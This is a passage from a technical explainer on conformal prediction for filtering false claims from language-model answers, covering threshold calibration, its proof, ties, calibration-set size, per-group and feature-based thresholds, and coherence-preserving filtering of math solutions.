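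## Setting the threshold from the calibration answers

Once every claim in the calibration answers has a score and a label, finding the threshold takes only sorting and counting. Under the no-false-claim target, the steps are:

1. For each calibration answer, find the highest-scoring false claim. Its score is the answer's conformity score. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible value.
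2. Sort the n conformity scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Set τ to the kth smallest conformity score. If k is n + 1, there is no such score, and τ is infinite.
5. In every new answer, keep the claims that score above τ.

A looser target changes only the first step. If the target allows two false claims, for instance, the conformity score is the third-highest score among the false claims.

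### An example with nine answers

Suppose an operator has labelled nine answers, and their sorted conformity scores are

0, 0, 0.31, 0.42, 0.55, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74, 0.93.

The two zeros come from answers with no false claims, and the 0.93 comes from an answer with a false claim that the scorer rated as very reliable. A new answer has five claims, scored 0.97, 0.90, 0.81, 0.70 and 0.52.

| α | (n + 1)(1 − α) | Rank k | Threshold τ | Claims kept |
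|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 7 | 0.66 | 0.97, 0.90, 0.81, 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.97, 0.90, 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 10 | infinite | none |

Raising the guarantee from 80% to 90% deletes two more claims because of a single badly scored claim in one calibration answer. Nine calibration answers are too few for a 95% guarantee. A finite threshold requires n to be at least (1 − α)/α, which is 4 answers for 80%, 9 for 90%, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

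The operator has to choose α before looking at these results, because the proof below assumes that the calibration answers did not influence the choice. Someone who sees the jump from 0.74 to 0.93 and then settles for 80% has broken that assumption.

The n + 1 in the formula matters most when n is small. With ten calibration answers and α = 0.1, the formula gives rank 10, so every calibration answer has to pass, and a new answer passes with probability 10/11, or 91%. If one of the ten were allowed to fail, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, and a new answer would pass with probability 9/11, or only 82%. Conformal risk control also accounts for the unseen answer, by adding 1 to the total loss.

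Standard percentile functions can also give the wrong threshold. For the nine scores above, a typical spreadsheet calculates the 90th percentile by interpolating between the top two, which gives about 0.78. At that threshold the new answer would keep three claims instead of one. Sorting the scores and picking the one at rank k is safer.

### Why the guarantee holds

Let R be the new answer's conformity score. Nobody knows R, because nobody has labelled the new answer, but it has a definite value. The proof has four steps:

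1. The filtered answer is free of false claims exactly when R ≤ τ. The filter keeps only claims above τ, and R is the score of the answer's highest false claim. If R ≤ τ, the filter deletes that claim and every other false one. If R > τ, it keeps at least that one.
2. The n + 1 conformity scores are exchangeable, because the answers are exchangeable and the same splitter, scorer and labeller process them all. If no two scores are equal, R is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
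3. R ≤ τ exactly when R has rank k or lower. If R is below the kth smallest calibration score, at most k − 1 calibration scores are below R. If R is above it, at least k are.
4. So k of the n + 1 equally likely ranks lead to a pass, and the probability is k/(n + 1).

Rounding up adds less than 1 to (n + 1)(1 − α), so k/(n + 1) lies between two limits:

1 − α ≤ P(no false claim kept) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

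The lower limit is the guarantee. It requires exchangeability, and it holds even when scores are tied, as long as the filter keeps only claims strictly above τ. The upper limit also requires distinct scores and a monotone target. Partial factuality is not monotone, because an answer can pass at a threshold below its conformity score, so Mohri and Hashimoto prove only the lower limit for it. When the upper limit holds, the filter is only slightly more cautious than the operator asked.

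### Ties

Conformity scores are often tied. Emmenegger and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence numbers cluster at a few values. Suppose the highest-scoring false claim scores below 0.9 in 60% of answers, exactly 0.9 in 30%, and above 0.9 in 10%. With a large calibration set and an 80% target, the threshold τ is 0.9.

If the filter keeps only claims scored above τ, it deletes every claim scored 0.9 and 90% of answers pass, which is safe but stricter than necessary. If it also keeps claims scored exactly τ, false claims scored 0.9 get through and only 60% of answers pass, so the guarantee fails. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* uses the first rule, while Mohri and Hashimoto, Cherian and colleagues, and Rehman and Yeh use the second. The two rules are equivalent when scores are distinct, because a new false claim almost never scores exactly τ.

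*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) adds a term to the upper limit to account for ties. The term is the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. Breaking ties with random noise removes it. In the example, the noise spreads the claims scored 0.9 over a narrow band and the threshold falls inside that band, so about 80% of answers pass. The noise has to be smaller than the gaps between real score values, or it will change the order of the scores.

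Ties at the bottom of the list are harmless. About three quarters of GPT-4's answers to the mathematics problems contained no error before filtering, so with a 70% target, τ would probably be the lowest possible value and the filter would keep every claim.

### How much depends on the calibration answers

The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, but an operator usually calibrates once and uses the same τ for thousands of answers. The long-run pass rate for that τ, meaning the share of all future filtered answers that will be free of false claims, can be above or below the target. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) questions the clinical relevance of the average guarantee because a hospital with an unlucky calibration set may get poor results.

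The size of the variation follows from a change of scale. Replace each conformity score by its percentile among all the answers that the system could give, so that 0.8 means that 80% of answers have a conformity score no higher. For n independent answers without ties, the percentiles are n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The long-run pass rate at τ is the kth smallest of them, and this quantity has a known distribution, the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean and variance are

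mean = k / (n + 1), variance = k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

Nothing about the model, the questions or the scorer enters these formulas. For an 80% target they give:

| Calibration answers | Average pass rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the pass rate is below 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80.8% | 7.6 points | 21% |
| 50 | 80.4% | 5.5 points | 16% |
| 100 | 80.2% | 3.9 points | 10% |
| 200 | 80.1% | 2.8 points | 4% |
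| 1,000 | 80.0% | 1.3 points | under 0.1% |

With 25 answers, 42% of calibration sets give a filter that falls short of 80%, and 9% give one that falls short of 70%.

Mohri and Hashimoto measured this variation by splitting the 50 labelled answers in each dataset into random halves a thousand times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the splits. Some of that variation comes from setting the threshold on only 25 answers, and some from testing it on only 25. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) describes this as a finite-sample effect that applies twice.

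*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives the exact distribution of empirical coverage for a test batch of any size. With 25 calibration and 25 test answers, the standard deviation is 10.8 points at an 80% target and 7.3 at a 90% target, so the measured 9 points are about what theory predicts. At the 80% target, the test answers account for about half of the variance.

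The same theory shows that little can be learned from average coverage over many random splits. For any fixed collection of answers with distinct conformity scores, the average over all possible splits is exactly k/(n + 1), however good or bad the scorer is. In Rehman and Yeh's study of questions that need several searches, each threshold came from 30 answers. At the 95% target the rank is 30, so theory predicts an average of 30/31, or 96.8%. Their six combinations of model and dataset averaged between 95.8% and 97.2% over 100 splits. This agreement confirms that the software works, but it is no evidence that a filter calibrated on one particular set of 30 answers will reach 95%.

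Checking some new answers narrows the uncertainty. From Marques's proof, if an operator labels m new answers after calibration and s of them pass, the probability that the next one passes is

(k + s) / (n + m + 1).

With 50 calibration answers and a 90% target, the threshold is the calibration score at rank 46. If 14 of the next 20 answers pass, the estimated chance that the following answer passes falls from 46/51 (90%) to 60/71 (85%). This calculation assumes that the new questions are exchangeable with the old ones, and a sharp drop may mean that they no longer are.

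### How many answers to label

The average guarantee holds for any n, so the choice of n depends on how much variation the operator can accept. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that 1,000 is enough for most purposes.

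Marques calculated the smallest calibration set that puts the long-run pass rate within a given distance of the target in at least 95% of cases. For a 90% target, it takes 128 answers to be within five points and 3,448 to be within one point. For an 80% target, it takes 241 and 6,142. A 95% target takes only 29 answers for five points, but that tolerance is loose, because a filter with a 90% pass rate makes twice as many errors as a 95% target allows.

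Labelling 1,000 answers by hand is expensive, even when annotators check only the highest-scoring claims. About 100 to 300 answers is a reasonable compromise for a single threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each group of questions requires about that many answers per group.

With small calibration sets, the exact number of answers also matters. At a 95% target, 30 answers put the threshold at the highest conformity score, so a single unusual answer can determine how much text the filter removes for every user. With 39 answers, (n + 1)(1 − α) is exactly 38, and the threshold drops to the second-highest score. The average pass rate falls from 96.8% to 95%, and the filter can keep more text. Rounding doesn't push the average pass rate above the target when α(n + 1) is a whole number.

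### A guarantee for the filter in use

An operator can also ask for a stronger promise, that the long-run pass rate is at least 1 − α for all but a small share δ of calibration sets. This takes a stricter threshold. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates obtain it by running the usual method at a lower error level, chosen from the Beta distribution. An equivalent recipe counts failures:

1. Find the largest number c for which the probability of c or fewer failures among n answers, if each fails with probability α, is at most δ.
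2. Set τ to the (n − c)th smallest conformity score, so that at most c calibration answers fail.

The reasoning is that a threshold with a true failure rate above α would rarely show so few failures. For a 90% pass rate and δ = 0.05, the ranks are:

| Calibration answers | Usual rank | Stricter rank | Average pass rate at the stricter rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 | 30 | 96.8% |
| 50 | 46 | 49 | 96.1% |
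| 100 | 91 | 96 | 95.0% |
| 200 | 181 | 188 | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 916 | 91.5% |

With 100 answers, the usual threshold falls short of 90% for 45% of calibration sets, and the stricter one does so for about 2%. The stricter threshold is the fifth-highest conformity score instead of the tenth-highest, so it can delete many more claims. With 1,000 answers, the difference is small. With fewer than 29 answers, no finite threshold gives this guarantee, because even a perfect calibration result could easily be luck.

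The exact calculation is much better than a general-purpose safety margin. The simplest margin, √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), is 12 percentage points for 100 answers, so no threshold could pass a 10% limit on errors, even with no failures. The exact method allows four failures. Atabuzzaman and colleagues have good reason to use a margin of this type, because they limit the share of false claims and the Beta distribution describes only outcomes that either pass or fail.

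Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, argue for guarantees about a single calibrated predictor in engineering, where an expensive simulation may supply only a few data points for each region of an aircraft. Their rule approaches the usual one as the calibration set grows. A company that labels 50 chatbot answers and deploys the filter once is in a similar position. The stricter rank is worth considering when a poor filter would do real harm.

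The stronger guarantee also needs a stronger assumption. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove it for answers drawn independently from one source, and they warn that exchangeability alone is not enough for their version. Marques derives the same Beta distribution from exchangeability, but for the pass rate over an infinite run of future answers from the same exchangeable sequence. In practice, 200 questions from five users are much further from independent than 200 questions from 200 users, and can behave like a far smaller sample.

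### A quick check before calibrating

A scorer is sometimes incompatible with a target, and an operator can check for this before labelling every claim. The operator labels only the claims with the highest score the scorer can give, then counts the answers where at least one of those claims is false. If that count is at least α(n + 1), rounded down, τ equals the top score and the filter removes every claim from every answer. With 50 answers and a 90% target, this happens when at least five answers contain a false claim with the top score.

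Breaking ties at random keeps only part of the text. Suppose 30% of answers contain one false claim with the top score. To bring the failure rate down to 10%, the filter must delete two thirds of all top-scored claims, true and false alike, and everything that scored lower. A second score breaks ties better than noise because it can separate some of the false claims from the true ones. Lowering the target below 70% would also bring τ below the top score in this example.

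The same count works at any other score. If more than a fraction α of the answers in a large calibration set contain a false claim scored 0.8 or higher, τ will be at least 0.8, and the filter will delete every claim scored 0.8 or lower.

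## Guarantees for particular kinds of question

The guarantee is an average over questions, so a filter calibrated to 90% can still serve some users badly. If common questions make up 80% of the total, and 95% of the filtered answers to them are free of false claims but only 70% of those about rare subjects are, the average is still 90%. Of every 100 answers, ten contain a false claim, and six of those ten are among the 20 about rare subjects.

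The marginal guarantee only loosely limits the failure rate within a group of questions, which can be as high as α / w if the group makes up a share w of all questions. With α = 0.1, a group that makes up 20% of questions could have errors in half its answers, and a group that makes up 10% or less has no protection.

Cherian and colleagues found this unevenness in biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They grouped the biographies by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page received in January 2023. About 9% of the subjects had at least a million views and 1.5% had fewer than a hundred. With a single threshold, the failure rate varied between groups, and answers about obscure people were substantially less likely to meet the target of at most three false claims. Noh and colleagues tested 2,000 of the same biographies, aiming for 80% of answers to contain no false claims. With a single threshold,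 85% of answers about the most-viewed people were error-free, compared with 74% for the least-viewed.

Groups can be based on features other than topic. Noh and colleagues also sorted medical answers by a risk index that rises with length, lists, numbers and words such as "always" or "cure", and falls with phrases such as "research shows". At the same 80% target, 84% of the low-risk answers passed, compared with 73% of the high-risk ones.

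As Cherian and colleagues note, earlier theoretical work proves that no method can offer a guarantee for every individual question without strong assumptions about the data, unless its output is too vague to be useful. Without those assumptions, a claim filter could meet such a guarantee only by deleting nearly every claim. The operator therefore has to choose which differences between questions the guarantee should account for.

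### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest remedy is to calibrate each group by itself:

1. Write a rule that assigns every answer to one group, using only the question and the unfiltered answer. Fix the rule before calibration.
2. Sort the calibration answers into groups.
3. In each group, set the threshold in the usual way, using only that group's conformity scores.
4. For a new question, find its group and apply that group's threshold.

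The usual proof then applies within each group. The overall guarantee holds too, because the overall pass rate is an average of the group pass rates, which are all at least 90%.

In the opening example, this would bring the pass rate to about 90% for both rare subjects, up from 70%, and common ones, down from 95%. People who ask about common subjects would see about twice as many errors but keep more of each answer, while people who ask about rare subjects would get shorter answers.

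Separate guarantees for each group require more labelling, because each group needs the 128 answers that Marques calculated for a 90% target with a five-point tolerance. An operator who labelled biographies at random would need about 8,500 to collect 128 about people with fewer than a hundred page views. Choosing 128 at random from each of the five groups requires only 640 biographies, and the guarantees remain valid because each threshold depends on one group alone.

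The exact rank also matters in small groups. Noh and colleagues' printed algorithm uses the rank n(1 − α) in each group, but their proof uses (n + 1)(1 − α). In a group with 20 calibration answers and a 90% target, the printed algorithm picks the 18th smallest score instead of the 19th, which lowers the average pass rate from 90.5% to 85.7%.

When they divided their data into 24 groups, the pass rates were close to the target on average but varied widely between runs. Their 1,500 calibration answers provided at most about 60 per group. They then merged the groups into eight clusters with similar conformity scores and set one threshold per cluster. Pass rates varied less between runs, but in some groups they were no longer centred on the target. Clustering lowers the guarantee for a group from 1 − α to 1 − α − ε, where ε is the largest gap between the group's cumulative distribution of conformity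 scores and its cluster's. Nobody knows ε exactly, and an operator would have to estimate it from the same small group that made clustering necessary.

### Groups that overlap

A biography of a Japanese footballer belongs to one group for nationality and another for profession, and the two may have different thresholds. The operator can safely apply the stricter one, because each group then gets a threshold at least as strict as its own and keeps its guarantee. With many groups, though, the strictest threshold for most answers will come from a group whose calibration sample made its threshold too strict by chance, and the filter will delete far more claims than it needs to.

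Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied this problem with 8,541 people and 77 overlapping groups based on attributes such as nationality, gender, professional sport and the number of facts that the Wikidata database records about a person. One of their methods starts with a single threshold and corrects it group by group. At each step, it finds the group whose pass rate is furthest from the target, giving more weight to larger groups, and replaces the threshold of everyone in that group with the group's own. It stops when the corrections no longer help. Someone in several groups keeps the threshold from the latest correction. Another method fits a formula for the threshold with one term for each group.

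With a single threshold, the average error across groups reached 10 percentage points in some settings, even though the overall pass rate was almost exactly on target. Both methods reduced the average error. For people with few facts in Wikidata, the formula cut the error at a 90% target from 5.6 to 1.7 points with Meta's Llama 2 7B and from 6.6 to 1.2 points with Mistral 7B.

The error rose for some groups, mostly by small amounts. For example, the step-by-step method raised it from 2.7 to 4.0 points for people from the Asia-Pacific region without an entry in the film database IMDb. Liu and Wu replaced the method's theoretical stopping rule with a less cautious one, so its results are measured rather than guaranteed. An operator who uses the method should check the most important groups separately.

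### A threshold that depends on features of the question

Grouping people into bands by page views can treat someone with 99 views differently from someone with 101 but the same as someone with 3. Cherian and colleagues instead make the threshold a smooth function of the question's features. They fit it by quantile regression, which finds a curve that a chosen share of the data falls below.

The fitting method penalizes each calibration answer according to how far its conformity score is from the curve. With α = 0.1, a score a distance r above the curve adds a penalty of 0.9r, and one r below it adds 0.1r. For a flat line, the total penalty is lowest at the 90th percentile of the scores. Raising the line slightly from there adds 0.1 per unit of height for each of the 90% of answers below it and removes 0.9 per unit for each of the 10% above it, so the two changes cancel. A curve that can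 bend balances the penalties in the same way, but its height can vary with the features.

For biographies with v page views, the curve was

g(v) = β₀ + β₁v + β₂v² + β₃v³,

and the calibration works as follows:

1. Compute the conformity scores of the calibration answers as usual.
2. Guess a value S for the new answer's unknown conformity score.
3. Fit the curve to all n + 1 answers, including the new one with its guessed score.
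4. Repeat with other guesses. The threshold is the highest guess that lies on or below its own curve at the new answer's features.

In practice, a shortcut avoids refitting the curve for every guess. The fit includes the new answer because a curve fitted only to the calibration answers fits them better than it fits a new one. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* applies the same idea to sets of sampled answers. In its simulations, a learned threshold fitted without the new answer came closer to the target than a single threshold did but still fell short on the hardest questions.

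The resulting guarantee, which is exact if the method breaks borderline cases at random, is

E[ f(X) × (pass − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f that the curve can take,

where X stands for the features and "pass" is 1 if the filtered answer meets the target and 0 otherwise. If the curve is a constant, this is the ordinary marginal guarantee. If it has one term per group, the pass rate is 1 − α in every group, even when groups overlap. With the page-view curve, f can be v itself, and the formula then says that the pass rate is 90% when each person counts in proportion to their page views. This is the rate for a service whose users look people up as often as Wikipedia's readers do (except for the most popular 5% of subjects, whose counts Cherian and colleagues capped).

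In the experiment, the pass rate was accurate at every level of popularity. Compared with a single threshold, the filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

The curve's guarantee covers only differences that its features describe. For the medical questions, these features were question length, answer length, and the mean and spread of the resampling scores. Noh and colleagues grouped the questions by whether the user wanted information, an interpretation of symptoms, or advice on what to do. At an 80% target, the curve gave pass rates of 76%, 84% and 85% for the three groups, whereas a single threshold gave 81%, 80% and 79%. Adapting to length and scores therefore made the pass rates less even across the groups. Noh and colleagues conclude that a linear function of simple features cannot capture such groups. But by the guarantee above, adding one term for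 each group would correct their pass rates, so the problem lies more in the choice of features than in the method.

### Learning the threshold from the question's text

If the operator doesn't know which differences matter, a model can look for them. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Their procedure has four steps:

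1. Convert each question into an embedding.
2. On 30% of the data, train a small neural network to predict the threshold that a question needs from its embedding.
3. On another 40%, divide each conformity score by the network's prediction and calibrate a single threshold on the results.
4. For a new question, divide the claim scores by the network's prediction and compare them with that threshold.

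The marginal guarantee holds however bad the network is, because the network stays fixed during calibration. No category has a guarantee of its own, so the evidence for those is experimental. Three models wrote 300 answers in each of eight categories. This table shows the share of Google's Gemma-3 12B answers that passed at an 80% target in five of the categories:

| Category | Single threshold | Learned from the text | Separate thresholds | Cherian and colleagues' method |
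|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Biographies | 75.4% | 79.8% | 79.7% | 82.5% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| Average distance from 80%, all eight categories | 6.5 points | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Separate thresholds came closest, but they require knowing each new question's category. The learned version did nearly as well without that information. It also kept slightly more claims per answer than the single threshold, 4.8 compared with 4.6, because it mostly moved deletions from one category to another. The share of claims deleted rose from 81% to 89% for artworks and fell from 85% to 81% for movies.

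These figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data. The pass rate for artworks had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across splits with the learned version and 4.3 with the single threshold. The learned version is still much better for artworks, where the single threshold's pass rate was 15 points too low. For landmarks, where the single threshold was already accurate, the learned version only adds variation.

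The weak categories also depend on the model. With a single threshold, answers about cities passed 86% of the time for Gemma and 79% for Mistral 7B. An operator who changes models can't assume that the old groups still cover the new model's weak categories.

### An error level that varies by question

Every method so far holds the error level fixed and lets the amount of text vary, so people who ask about difficult subjects get very short answers. Cherian and colleagues also tried fixing roughly how much text the filter should keep and letting the error level vary.

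For the answer about shingles vaccines, the filter deleted nearly everything when it used a single threshold at 90%. With the varying level, it kept almost all of the answer and reported a 63% probability that the answer contained no false claim. The two versions also used different scores, since the 63% version used the learned mixture and the 90% version used resampling alone.

Choosing the level takes a set of answers separate from the final calibration set. For the medical questions, the procedure described by Cherian and colleagues was:

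1. Split these answers into two halves.
2. On one half, fit feature-dependent thresholds at 50 error levels between 0 and 1.
3. For each answer in the other half, find the lowest error level from which the filter always keeps at least 70% of the claims. This needs no correctness labels, because it only involves counting claims.
4. Fit a function that predicts this level from the features, aiming for most answers to reach 70%. Limit its output to between 0.1 and 0.5, so that the stated probability is never below 50% or above 90%.
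5. Calibrate on fresh labelled answers by quantile regression, with each answer's own error level in the cost.

A number like 63% is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 63% of the answers given that number are free of error. Cherian and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast, where it should rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Step 5 does not ensure calibration by itself. Suppose the system states 90% for half of its answers and 50% for the other half, but 70% of each half are free of error. The average stated level is then correct at 70%, but both stated levels are wrong. In a simulation where the regression used only a constant, the stated levels had no relation to the true ones.

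Cherian and colleagues fix this by making the stated level itself a feature, with a term for every five-point band, so that the guarantee applies within each band. For example, among answers with a stated level between 60% and 65%, the share without a false claim matches the average stated level. In their tests on medical questions, stated and actual levels agreed closely from 50% to 85%.

The 63% still describes a band of answers, not the shingles answer itself, and answers about vaccines could do worse than others in the same band. An operator can add a term for every combination of band and topic, but this soon leaves few calibration answers for each. Eight bands and five topics make 40 combinations, so a calibration set of 2,354 answers has about 59 for each on average. Cherian and colleagues warn that so many terms can also slow the computation and reduce the amount of text kept.

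### Is a lower stated level acceptable?

Noh and colleagues argue that it is not in fields such as medicine and law, where users need a fixed and high guarantee. They compared the varying level with their own method, MACI, on biographies. They set the varying level to keep about as much text as MACI kept at a fixed 90% target:

| Page views | Varying level: error-free | Varying level: claims kept | MACI at 90%: error-free | MACI at 90%: claims kept |
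|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 71% | 24% | 91% | 29% |
| Medium | 73% | 26% | 90% | 27% |
| High | 74% | 28% | 90% | 31% |
| All | 72% | 26% | 90% | 28% |

MACI was better on both measures in every group, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varying the level. Part of MACI's advantage comes from its own scores and product rule, which kept more text than the other method even when both used a fixed level. An operator could combine better scores with a varying level, but Noh and colleagues did not test this.

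With a varying level, the guarantee is that stated levels match actual ones, so 72% would be a failure only if the levels stated for these biographies did not average about 72%. Noh and colleagues' table does not include that average.

The argument for varying levels is that an answer with an accurate 63% level is more informative than a nearly empty answer. This is reasonable for someone who will check with a pharmacist anyway and wants to know what to ask, but weaker for someone who acts on the answer directly. Out of a thousand answers with a stated level of 63%, about 370 contain at least one false claim, and the level does not identify which claims are false. Cherian and colleagues tested whether the stated levels were accurate, but not whether readers treat 63% differently from 90%. Liu and Wu consider guarantees below about 80% often too weak to be useful in practice.

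The stated level also falls where the model is weakest. Readers who ask about obscure subjects get the least reliable answers and may also find them the hardest to check. A fixed level protects these readers from errors by giving them shorter answers.

Noh and colleagues' objection is therefore convincing for people who act without checking, but it applies to low levels, not to levels that vary between questions. Cherian and colleagues chose the 50% floor, and an operator can set a higher one. Cherian and colleagues also suggest stricter levels for high-stakes questions. A medical service could require 95% for questions about doses and 90% for everything else, and refer the user to a professional when too little text remains after filtering.

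Another option is to calibrate two fixed levels, such as 90% and 60%, with the same claim scores. Claims that pass the stricter threshold appear as ordinary text, and those that pass only the looser one appear in a list marked as doubtful. The ordinary text has at least a 90% probability of containing no false claim, and the two parts together have at least a 60% probability. For the shingles question, almost every claim would be in the doubtful list, but the reader could see which ones to check.

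## Claims that depend on other claims

When the filter deletes a step in a calculation, the next step may still be true, but the reader can lose the reason for believing it. A birth date in a biography doesn't depend on the sentence before it in this way. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word problem that asks how much John pays for physical therapy if he goes twice a week for six weeks, two hours at a time, at $125 an hour.

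| Step | Solution | After claim-by-claim filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He went 6 × 2 = 12 times | kept |
| 2 | Each session cost 2 × 125 = $250 | deleted |
| 3 | So he paid 250 × 12 = $3,000 | kept |
| 4 | Answer: $3,000 | kept |

Every remaining line is true, so the answer meets the no-false-claim target, but step 3 uses a figure of $250 that appears nowhere else. A resampling score can easily cause this, because another correct solution might multiply 24 hours by $125 and never mention the cost of a session, which gives step 2 little support.

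When each step of a solution relies on the one before, deleting steps usually leaves a gap in the argument. If the filter deletes one step of an eight-step solution, the argument stays whole only if that step is the last, so seven of the eight possible deletions leave a gap. If it deletes two steps, 27 of the 28 possible pairs leave one. The guarantee doesn't rule out these gaps because its proof counts an answer as correct whenever the reference entails each claim in it. In mathematics, the reference entails every true result, so a true result still counts as correct after the filter deletes its derivation.

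By that standard, claim-by-claim filtering does well on mathematics. About 75% of GPT-4's answers to Mohri and Hashimoto's 50 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, contained no error. Deleting roughly 10% of the claims raised this by about 15 percentage points. The filtered answer can also be a useful partial solution. In the problem about i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, for instance, filtering deletes the value of the middle term, but the reader can calculate it (−i) directly from the question and get the sum, i. When the missing step is an idea, the reader may not be able to supply it.

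### Keeping claims together with their supports

Rubin-Toles and colleagues replace the no-false-claim standard with a stricter one, coherent factuality. An answer meets it if every claim follows from the claims before it, the question and the reference. In symbols, for kept claims c₁ to cₘ,

cᵢ is deducible from (c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁), the question and the reference, for every i.

"Deducible" is deliberately left undefined, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need an explanation in a school textbook. The labeller decides whether a step counts as deducible. The reference facts also depend on the question, since a proof that √2 is irrational cannot assume that result. The standard does not require relevance, so a true and well-supported digression passes.

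To apply this standard, the filter needs a dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. In the therapy problem, arrows run from steps 1 and 2 to step 3, and from step 3 to step 4. A claim's supports are all the claims that lead to it along the arrows, so step 4 has three. The filter deletes the claims that score at or below τ, then deletes every claim that has lost a support. Suppose steps 1 to 4 score 0.90, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95:

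| Threshold τ | Steps above τ | Steps kept with their supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 0.50 | 1, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 1, 4 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 4 | none |

A single low score on step 2 removes everything that rests on it.

Calibration uses the sets in the last column. As τ falls, an answer with n claims produces at most n + 1 of these sets. The answer's conformity score is the threshold just before the first faulty set appears, and the operator takes the usual quantile of these scores. Equivalently, each claim has an effective score, which is the lowest score among the claim and its supports. The filter keeps exactly the claims whose effective score is above τ. If the graph is right, the conformity score is the highest effective score among the claims that are false or do not follow from their supports.

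This is why the stricter standard can be met without losing much text. Suppose a false claim scores 0.95 but rests on another false claim that scores 0.30. The ordinary conformity score is 0.95 and the coherent one is 0.30, which helps to lower the threshold for every answer. An operator who sets the threshold in the ordinary way and deletes unsupported claims afterwards doesn't get this benefit. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested that shortcut and found that its answers were coherent but that it often deleted more than the target required.

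They also used the graph to adjust the scores. A claim's new score is the average of its own score and the median score of the claims that rely on it. In the therapy problem, step 2 rises from 0.40 to 0.64 because steps 3 and 4, which rely on it, have high scores. All three steps are then more likely to be kept.

To build the graph, Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, the numbered claims and two worked examples, and asked for a grid of zeros and ones in which a 1 in row j and column i means that claim j relies on claim i. They told the model to record reliance even when the reasoning is wrong. The whole procedure took eight model calls per problem, at a cost of less than ten cents. The method does not suit biographies, where the graphs made no sense and contained cycles because facts about a person have no natural order of proof.

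### What coherence costs on mathematics problems

Rubin-Toles and colleagues reused GPT-4's answers from Mohri and Hashimoto's study. Their filter kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% of them at 85%. Claim-by-claim filtering kept about 90% of the claims at 90% factuality under its looser standard, so requiring coherence removed roughly another tenth of the claims. The claim-by-claim filter missed its targets when people judged its output by the coherent standard.

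The coherent answers also seem easier to check. GPT-4o read pairs of filtered answers, one from each method, and reported whether each contained an error. It misjudged 19% of the coherent answers and 37% of the others, mostly by reporting errors in answers that had none. The test used no human readers, and a model may mistake a missing step for an error.

In another test, GPT completed the filtered solutions. Starting from the question alone, it made an error in 28% of solutions.

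| Target for the filtered text | Errors when completing coherent text | Errors when completing claim-by-claim text |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 26% |
| 90% | 11% | 17% |
| 85% | 14% | 19% |

The gap at 95% is large, but there are so few problems that the gaps in the other two rows amount to only two or three solutions each.

Coherent text can still leave out the final answer. At the 90% target, 64% of the error-free coherent answers contained the correct final answer, the same share as with claim-by-claim filtering. In a problem that asks for the smallest number in a function's domain, the coherent version stops at (2x − 11)(5) ≥ 0, one line before the answer of 11/2. The claim-by-claim version omits that inequality but gives the answer.

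### Training the scores with the graph in place

At stricter targets, resampling scores remove much more. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, learn a better score by training it through the whole filtering procedure, as Cherian and colleagues did for independent claims. The graph makes this harder because whether one claim survives depends on yes-or-no decisions about others. Hittesdorf and colleagues smooth all of these decisions, as Cherian and colleagues smoothed the threshold. They combine a claim's supports in a weighted geometric mean, which falls towards zero if any one support is nearly deleted. Training then adjusts the score to keep as many true claims as possible. They prove that the smooth version approaches the original procedure as the smoothing decreases, and they use the original for the final filtering.

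The score is a weighted sum of up to 30 features, including the resampling count, the claim's position and its place in the graph. The evaluation used GPT-5-mini's answers to 202 MATH problems, with an average of 7.3 claims per answer.

| Target | Claims kept, resampling score | Claims kept, learned score | Error-free answers, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.33 | 5.99 | 89.6% |
| 95% | 1.44 | 2.31 | 95.6% |
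| 97% | 0.73 | 1.76 | 96.6% |

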